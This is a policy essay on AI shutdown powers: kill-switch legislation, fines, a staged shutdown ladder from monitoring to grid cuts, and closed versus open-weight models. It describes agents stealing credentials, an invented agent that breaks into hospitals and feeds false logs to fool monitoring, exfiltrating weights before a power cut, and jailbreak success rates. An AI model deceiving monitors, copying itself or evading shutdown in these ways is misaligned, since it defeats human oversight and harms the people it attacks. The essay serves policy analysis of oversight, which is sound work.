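Rep. Ted Lieu wants the bill passed this year, according to an article republished by his office. It was still a proposal in late October, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The same deadline applies to two related bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Rep. Thomas Kean Jr. in the House.

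### What refusing would cost

The table compares the penalties a company could face under each law.

| Law | Can officials order a model off? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Only for foreign users | For a wilful violation, $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the EU market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
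| California's SB 53 | No | $1 million for each breach of its reporting and safety-plan rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes | $20 million a day for defying an order; $2 million a day for other violations, such as having no working switch |

For the largest developers, fines alone might not be enough to make them comply. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year that earns half of it from its newest model takes in about $41 million a day from that model. It could pay the full fine of $20 million a day under the House bill and still have $21 million a day left, before the cost of running the model. The largest EU fine would be $900 million, or about 22 days of the model's sales.

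The fines would also come late, because Homeland Security would first have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard. The bill forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch in time.

People who violate export law can go to prison, and that threat probably did more than any fine to make Anthropic's leaders obey in June. The House bill contains no criminal penalties, but it lets Homeland Security refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order the company to comply. A judge can keep raising fines for contempt and can jail executives who defy an order, so few companies would hold out for long. But the model could keep running until the judge rules.

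Officials can easily find a company that openly refuses to shut down its model. They would face a harder problem if the company did not believe the warning, could not be reached or had lost control of its own systems.

### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, rank the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system from least to most disruptive. Each is used when the earlier ones have failed.

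| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer or the business using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it from the network and revoke its passwords voluntarily | The developer or cloud company | The agent has passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
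| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data center's operator | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the grid power | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines outside the United States |

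In 2026, only the early steps have been tested in practice. In the Hugging Face incident, the first step failed. The agents had stolen credentials, which is the kind of problem expected at the second step. The third step worked, except that one checkpoint was overlooked.

The fifth step shows how badly existing law fits AI shutdowns. A 1934 communications law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or threat of war. Using it against a single software agent would require the president to proclaim such a threat, and would invite an immediate lawsuit.

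Colgan and colleagues give an example in which the first three steps fail. A mid-sized company licenses the weights of a closed frontier model, trains it further for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented space in a shared data center. The license limits what the company may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the running agent. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new accounts for itself and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the company false logs, so the company's own monitoring shows nothing wrong.

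The example is invented, but most of its parts have precedents. Developers install closed models on machines they cannot reach, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. The least tested assumption is that an agent could keep up the deception for weeks.

The failures in the example are also connected. A capable AI system could cause several of them by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or by breaking into the systems that would carry it out. Multiplying separate failure rates for each step would therefore be a mistake. If each of the first four steps failed independently a fifth of the time, all four would fail together in about one emergency in 600. If an AI system were trying to defeat them, they could all fail together far more often.

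### Why cutting the power may not work

Colgan and colleagues argue that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's electricity fast enough to stop a runaway system. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that American electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site in an emergency of this kind. The rules are also designed for local dangers, whereas software in one building can harm people thousands of miles away. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but by then the system might have copied itself elsewhere.

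The paper lists five ways a power cut could fail. Several are legal or institutional, and another is that officials may not know where the agent is running. One copy of a large model can run on a single server, which might be one of thousands in a building shared by several businesses. If officials knew only the building, they would have to cut power to every tenant.

Backup power is the most obvious physical obstacle. Data centers have batteries and generators because their customers pay for uninterrupted service, and these kept sites running in the two power losses that Colgan and colleagues cite. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts also switched to their own supplies almost at once after a power line fault in northern Virginia in July 2024, according to the body that oversees the North American grid's reliability.

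The federal government now relies on data centers' ability to run on backup power. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on backup generators to leave more grid power for air conditioning. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes an October order that allowed a power distributor to move large customers to backup supplies if needed. Both measures were meant to reduce demand on the grid on the assumption that the computers would keep running, whereas a shutdown requires them to stop.

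Many data centers store enough fuel to run their backup generators for at least a day. A connection of 1 gigabit a second can carry 10.8 terabytes in 24 hours, enough for ten copies of a one-terabyte model. A power cut that left the network connected could therefore alert an AI agent and give it a day to copy the model elsewhere. Officials would do better to cut the network first, or to send someone into the building to turn off the right machines and their backup supply.

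Colgan and colleagues see a power cut as most useful against a moderately dangerous system that runs on known machines and that its developer cannot stop. They acknowledge that a power cut would not stop an agent that could set itself up on other machines faster than people could find it. If a system threatened millions of lives, officials would probably ignore the legal obstacles.

Even there, officials would seldom need the electricity company. Most data center operators would turn off a customer's server if the FBI called with convincing evidence. The gap in electricity law matters mainly when the operator refuses or can't be reached. The gap is worth closing, but a quick way to compel the operator would probably prevent more harm than the authority to cut off the building's electricity.

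### Who should hold the switch

Supporters of the House bill want one official to have clear authority before the next emergency. Lieu's office describes the use of export law in June as awkward, and the bill would at least replace it with stated triggers, a duty to consult and a route to court. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their own models. The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring this ability, but the question as they describe it was not about who should control shutdowns.

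Opponents worry about how a government would use the power to order a shutdown. An official who can switch off a company's main product can also use the threat to win an unrelated dispute. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that under the bill the decision would fall to the Trump administration, which was in court with Anthropic throughout the summer. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the export order and said it showed the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. None of this proves that the order was political.

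*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what the order would shut off and when it would be justified. The House bill specifies who would give the order but is less precise about what it would cover and when it would be justified. An order could mean anything from slowing a model to switching it off, and the bill defines losing control broadly enough to include minor faults.

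The consultation duty is a weak safeguard because all three officials involved serve the president and the Secretary may overrule the other two. In an essay published days before the June order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessors find it unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The bill requires no outside assessment. Because an assessment would take time, Congress could let the Secretary stop a model for a few days without one but require independent findings to extend the order. This approach would have suited the June dispute over the jailbreak.

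Some critics oppose any mandatory switch. The CyberScoop commentary warns that it could create new weaknesses in digital systems and confirm European fears that Washington can turn off American technology at will. The first concern is reasonable, since anyone who stole the credentials for a switch could cut off hospitals and banks. But developers can already withdraw their hosted models within minutes, so the bill would add little risk for those services. The risk would grow if the government demanded its own connection to the switch, but under the bill, companies carry out the orders themselves.

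In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) points to a different gap: the United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate a frontier model's security risks, and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The bill's milder measures would help provide such remedies. If officials could have ordered Anthropic to block a few kinds of request while it repaired the filter, they might not have needed to cut off everyone's access to the model.

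Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how anyone would carry it out. This is a small problem when a model runs on its developer's own service, because the developer knows how to withdraw it. The problem is serious in their example of the mid-sized hacking company, which would probably earn too little to fall under the House bill. The bill would not cover the data center either, because it rents out space and does not operate the model. Homeland Security could order the developer to shut the model down, but the developer would have no way to do it.

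## How much more stoppable closed models are than open-weight ones

A developer that licenses its weights to another company may be unable to stop the copies running there. The developer of an open-weight model has this problem with every copy that others run, from the day it publishes the weights. Governments could still make an open-weight model harder to find and more expensive to run. How much more effective they would be against a closed model depends on whether they want to stop one particular system or keep an ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, from people who would misuse it.

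### What an authority could do about an open-weight model

An authority would probably start with the websites that distribute the weights, especially Hugging Face. Deleting the files there would stop new downloads from that site, but it would have to happen quickly, because the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 take only about three and a half hours to download at 1 gigabit a second. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Many of these were probably automated systems fetching the same file again, but if only one download in a thousand left a new private copy, that would still add 3,000 copies a month.

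The authority could also order commercial hosts to stop serving the model. Companies such as Fireworks run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. They can block a model's name at the gateway, just as a closed developer can. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported in August 2026 that Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. No one seems to have published the share of open-weight use that runs through such hosts.

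That share is probably high for the largest models, because few organizations own enough chips to run them for many users. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that even Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to supply the missing capacity. If the main hosts obeyed a shutdown order, most businesses using the model would lose access to it.

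After that, the authority would have to rely on the cost of hardware. In early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the chips needed to run DeepSeek v3, then one of the two best open-weight models, at $256,000 or more. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, has roughly three trillion parameters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, so it probably needs similar machines. Hyperstack's test of Kimi K3 cost $64 an hour, and at that rate a month of continuous use would cost about $46,000.

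These prices keep out casual users and limit how many people one private copy can serve, but they would not stop a criminal group, which might not need a copy running all month. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

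Over time, models also need less powerful hardware to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes one from August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. An authority that relied on expensive hardware to keep an ability away from criminals could expect about a year of protection.

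The best time to stop an open-weight model is before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. It launched K3.1 Pro on October 24 and published the weights on November 4. For those ten or eleven days each model was closed, and Moonshot could have withdrawn it as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases of this kind because they let a developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. But only Moonshot or the Chinese government could have acted in that time, and ten days is a short time to discover a problem.

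### Copies that no order would reach

Once the weights are public, private copies are the main obstacle to shutting a model down. Nobody keeps a list of them, and a copy on a disconnected server gives no outward sign that it is running. Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing these copies.

Modified versions make the search harder. Users retrain open-weight models, compress them and publish the results under new names. A website that looks for exact copies of the original file will miss these, because even a small change gives the file a different digital fingerprint. Casper and colleagues found thousands of text models that people had retrained specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These tools still circulate,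 even though the material is illegal almost everywhere and police pursue it.

An American order would bind an American host such as Fireworks but not one in China, where the developers of the strongest open-weight models are based. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also miss many American hosts, because it covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the system in question. No government seems to have ordered the removal of a leading open-weight model yet, so it is hard to know how many hosts would cooperate.

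Law-abiding customers of well-known hosts are therefore the most likely to lose an open-weight model in a shutdown, while foreign governments, criminals with their own servers, and enthusiasts who downloaded it early are the most likely to keep it. Withdrawing a closed model cuts off good and bad customers alike, which is an advantage even though it is hard on the good ones.

### How long an ability stays out of reach

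Shutting down a model removes an ability from the world only if nobody else can supply it, and for a frontier model that is true for a limited time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each open-weight model, he measured the time between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on a combined index of tests and the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

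By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, level with Fable 5. If the US government had kept Fable 5 off the market permanently from June 12, anyone with the hardware could have downloaded a higher-scoring model by November 4, so the ban would have delayed access to that level of performance by at most 145 days.

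The lag is longer for hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability six to seven months earlier. From its own tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag was four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

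Such estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the lag in ordinary use is longer than those tests suggest. Raschka points out that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

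An open-weight model can match a closed one on most work and still lack its most dangerous skill. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave the open-weight model Kimi K3 known software flaws and asked it to build attacks on them. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never produced the most serious result, code that lets an attacker take over the target. The best hacking models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training on another model's answers, might explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a rival training on Claude's answers would see few examples of them.

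If that explanation is right, the filters gained only a few months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written for Anthropic in September, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so five months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners. The gap was this short even though, according to Maier, Moonshot had deliberately reduced the model's skill at writing attacks before publishing it.

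The lag runs from the closed model's release, so a later shutdown keeps a new ability scarce for less time. If open-weight models take six and a half months to match a new hacking ability, withdrawing the closed model in its first week keeps the ability scarce for more than six months. Withdrawing it after five months does so for only about six weeks, and withdrawing it after seven months has no effect on scarcity. Even a late shutdown can remove a fault peculiar to one model, because an equally capable rival would not have it.

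A lag helps only if defenders use the time. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners, given early access to Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw is quicker than fixing it. Krikorian cites figures showing that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of them, or 6%. A six-month lag is enough to protect software whose owners install fixes promptly, but it is probably too short for much of the rest.

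### What weaker models could do in June

In the June withdrawal, there may have been no lag between closed and open-weight models. Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic later gave the same problems to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

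Anthropic ran these tests on its own product while trying to get it back on sale, and does not appear to have published the prompts or the full results. But officials and Amazon had the same report and could have repeated the tests, so a false claim would have been risky. The tests are good evidence that withdrawing Fable 5 did not remove the particular help Amazon's researchers had obtained, since anyone who wanted it could have downloaded Kimi K2.7.

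They are not evidence that Kimi K2.7 could replace Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for an attacker. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Kimi K3, a later and larger model than K2.7, still failed all 41 of the government testers' hardest attempts in July. If officials feared that someone would soon get past all of Fable 5's filters, they wanted to contain an ability that no downloadable model yet had.

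### A simple model of a full stop

A rough estimate of the chance of a full shutdown is n × d × r, where n is the chance that someone notices the problem, d is the chance that those with the authority then decide to stop the model, and r is the chance that the shutdown then reaches every copy. If the shutdown succeeds, the public is exposed to the danger for the total time it takes to notice the problem, decide to stop the model, and reach every copy.

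The figures below are invented, but the closed model's nine days and five hours are close to what happened at OpenAI in July and at Anthropic in June.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone notices | 70% | 50% |
| Chance of a decision to stop | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of reaching every copy | 95% | 1% |
| Chance of a full stop | 33% | 0.25% |
| Time to notice | 9 days | 20 days |
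| Time to decide | 2 days | 10 days |
| Time to reach the copies | 5 hours | 3 days for commercial hosts; no limit for private copies |
| Exposure | About 11 days | 33 days through commercial hosts; no limit through private copies |

On these numbers, a full stop is about 130 times as likely for the closed model, nearly all because the open-weight model is harder to reach. Making the open-weight model as easy to reach as the closed one would raise its chance of a full stop from 0.25% to 24%, while making people as likely to notice its problems would raise it only to 0.35%.

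The closed model still keeps running in two cases out of three, and better engineering would hardly help. Perfect reach would raise the chance of a full stop only from 33% to 35%. Guaranteeing that someone notices the problem would raise it to 48%, and guaranteeing the decision to shut down would raise it to 67%. Better engineering would also do little to shorten the exposure. A switch that worked instantly would cut it by less than 2%, while halving the time to notice would cut it by 40%.

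The result also depends on the scope of the shutdown. If an authority wants only to stop commercial hosts in its own country and has a 90% chance of reaching all of them, the open-weight model's chance of being stopped in that sense is about 23%, not far below the closed model's. That might satisfy a government worried about a chatbot that gives teenagers bad advice, but not a government worried about a foreign spy agency.

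The calculation leaves out two things that would change the figures. First, if a company profits from a model, the chance of a decision depends on how strong the evidence is, so n and d tend to rise and fall together. Second, an open-weight model may be easier to check in some respects, because any researcher can examine its weights, while outsiders can examine a closed model only as far as its developer allows.

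### Five dangers compared

The table applies the comparison to five kinds of danger.

| Danger | If the model is closed | If the weights are public | Advantage of the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | The host can close accounts or withdraw the model | A host can close accounts, but a banned customer can run a private copy | Large until an equivalent is available to download, then small |
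| Flaw found after release | The developer can replace the version it serves | The developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it | Large if attackers want the flawed version, moderate otherwise |
| Agent acting outside its task | The operator can stop the agent, and the developer can cut off the model | Only the operator, or the host it rents from, can act | Moderate, because the harness may switch to another model |
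| Model used only inside the company | Only the developer can stop it | The same, until the developer publishes it | None |
| Stolen copy | The developer cannot stop it | Thieves have no need to steal it | None after the theft |

Two OpenAI models illustrate the second row. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI could roll back the flattering GPT-4o update but could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b. Still, most people who run an open-weight model want it to work well and would install a corrected version if a flaw was hurting them. The closed model has a much larger advantage when the flaw is useful to someone, such as when a model turns out to be good at designing a toxin.

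An agent built on a closed model is easier to stop because the developer can act as well as the operator. If a small business loses control of an agent built on Claude, Anthropic can close the account, but if the agent runs an open-weight model on the business's own server, there may be nobody else who knows it exists. The developer's help matters most when the operator is asleep, incompetent or malicious.

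The last two rows matter because closed developers probably have the most dangerous unreleased models and the weights most worth stealing. Keeping weights private doesn't protect the public from a company that misjudges its own experiment, and it protects against thieves only as long as the company's security holds.

### The case that the advantage is large

Supporters of closed models mainly argue that releasing weights cannot be undone. AISI writes that the options to monitor a model, improve its safeguards and withdraw it are then "lost permanently". Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of a catastrophe so far should not reassure anyone, because people may not discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold until after its release. On this view, keeping weights private is a form of insurance, which has value even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

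Recent tests support part of this case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic and the developer of GLM are competitors, but SaferAI's result for the earlier model is consistent with this finding. A closed developer can therefore often prevent misuse without shutting a model down, which may matter more than being able to shut it down.

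Once a downloadable model can do the same harm as a closed one, switching off the closed model no longer protects anyone from criminals who can run the other. A single developer can bring this about for everybody. If four companies keep their weights private and a fifth publishes an equally capable model, the four can still correct their own models' faults, but they can no longer keep the ability from the public. The fact that published weights cannot be recalled is therefore a very strong argument against being the first to publish a dangerous ability, but a weaker one against publishing it after others have.

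### The case that it is marginal

In their 2024 paper on the societal impact of open foundation models, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that a model should be judged by how much risk it adds to what already exists. If an attacker can already get harmful instructions from a search engine or an older model, releasing or withdrawing another model that gives the same instructions changes the danger little.

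Anthropic has adopted much the same test for jailbreaks. In the severity scale it proposed after the June dispute, a jailbreak scores low on "capability gain" if widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do what the jailbreak makes possible. The other three criteria are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's tests were right.

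Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, applied similar reasoning to Mythos. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he revisited his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but "an acceleration" rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3, which he considered equally capable, had been public for over a month without causing obvious disaster.

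A rush of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which people in the industry called Black October. Lambert still largely stands by his claim but says he is nervous about it. He notes that an attacker who has an exploit still needs to get it to a victim, for instance by luring Firefox users to a malicious website. That is a fair point, but a month or two is too short to judge the harm from a new hacking tool, especially since victims may not discover a break-in until much later. Defenders had also already used Mythos Preview for five months by the time of GLM-5.3. An open release in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had done that work.

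More generally, judging each model by what it adds can miss a gradual increase in danger. Suppose that every two months someone publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last. No single release would add enough to justify a restriction, yet after two years the total increase could be enormous. An authority can avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest rival. The comparison with the rival shows whether withdrawing one model would help today, while the comparison with the starting point shows whether the public needs other protection, such as faster software updates.

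Marginal reasoning also favours keeping the weights of the most capable models closed, because a model with a unique ability adds to what is already available. Someone who accepts this reasoning can therefore support keeping the weights of the strongest hacking model private for six months and then publishing them.

### The case that it is illusory or harmful

Days after the June order, Krikorian wrote that it had not made anyone safer. He argued that an export control works on something that exists in one place, while Mythos's abilities were spreading. GPT-5.5 had completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. Moonshot and Zhipu released new open models around the time of the ban. Risky Business's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reached a similar conclusion that month, after the cyber agencies of the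 United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had urged organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

Krikorian also thinks shutdowns do harm. In a single Firefox release, his company, Mozilla, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. He believes open access generally favours defenders, who are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. He cites a group of more than 80 security leaders, headed by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, that called the shutdown reckless because it took tools from defenders while comparable abilities existed elsewhere.

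They were right about the jailbreak, if Anthropic's tests are accurate, and about the harm to defenders. Their argument about the ability as a whole was weaker. GPT-5.5 was a closed model that OpenAI could also have withdrawn, so its existence showed that the government had restricted too few companies, not that restriction was impossible. The downloadable models of June and July were well behind. Krikorian conceded at the time that the new releases did not prove that they equaled Mythos, and that an export control can provide "friction and time".

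His own example also shows that closed weights can give defenders a head start. Mozilla found those 271 bugs with a model that Anthropic had given to selected defenders and that criminals could not download. If the weights had been public, defenders and criminals would have started on the same day. The experiment by Ament and colleagues suggests that criminals might then have exploited some of the bugs first, since GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox users after a fix was published but before it reached their computers.

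This kind of selective access addresses much of the complaint about harm, provided the authority can tell defenders from attackers. In late June, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to a list of organizations once the US government had approved it. No one could do that with Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its weights are equally available to a hospital's security team and to the people trying to break into the hospital's systems.
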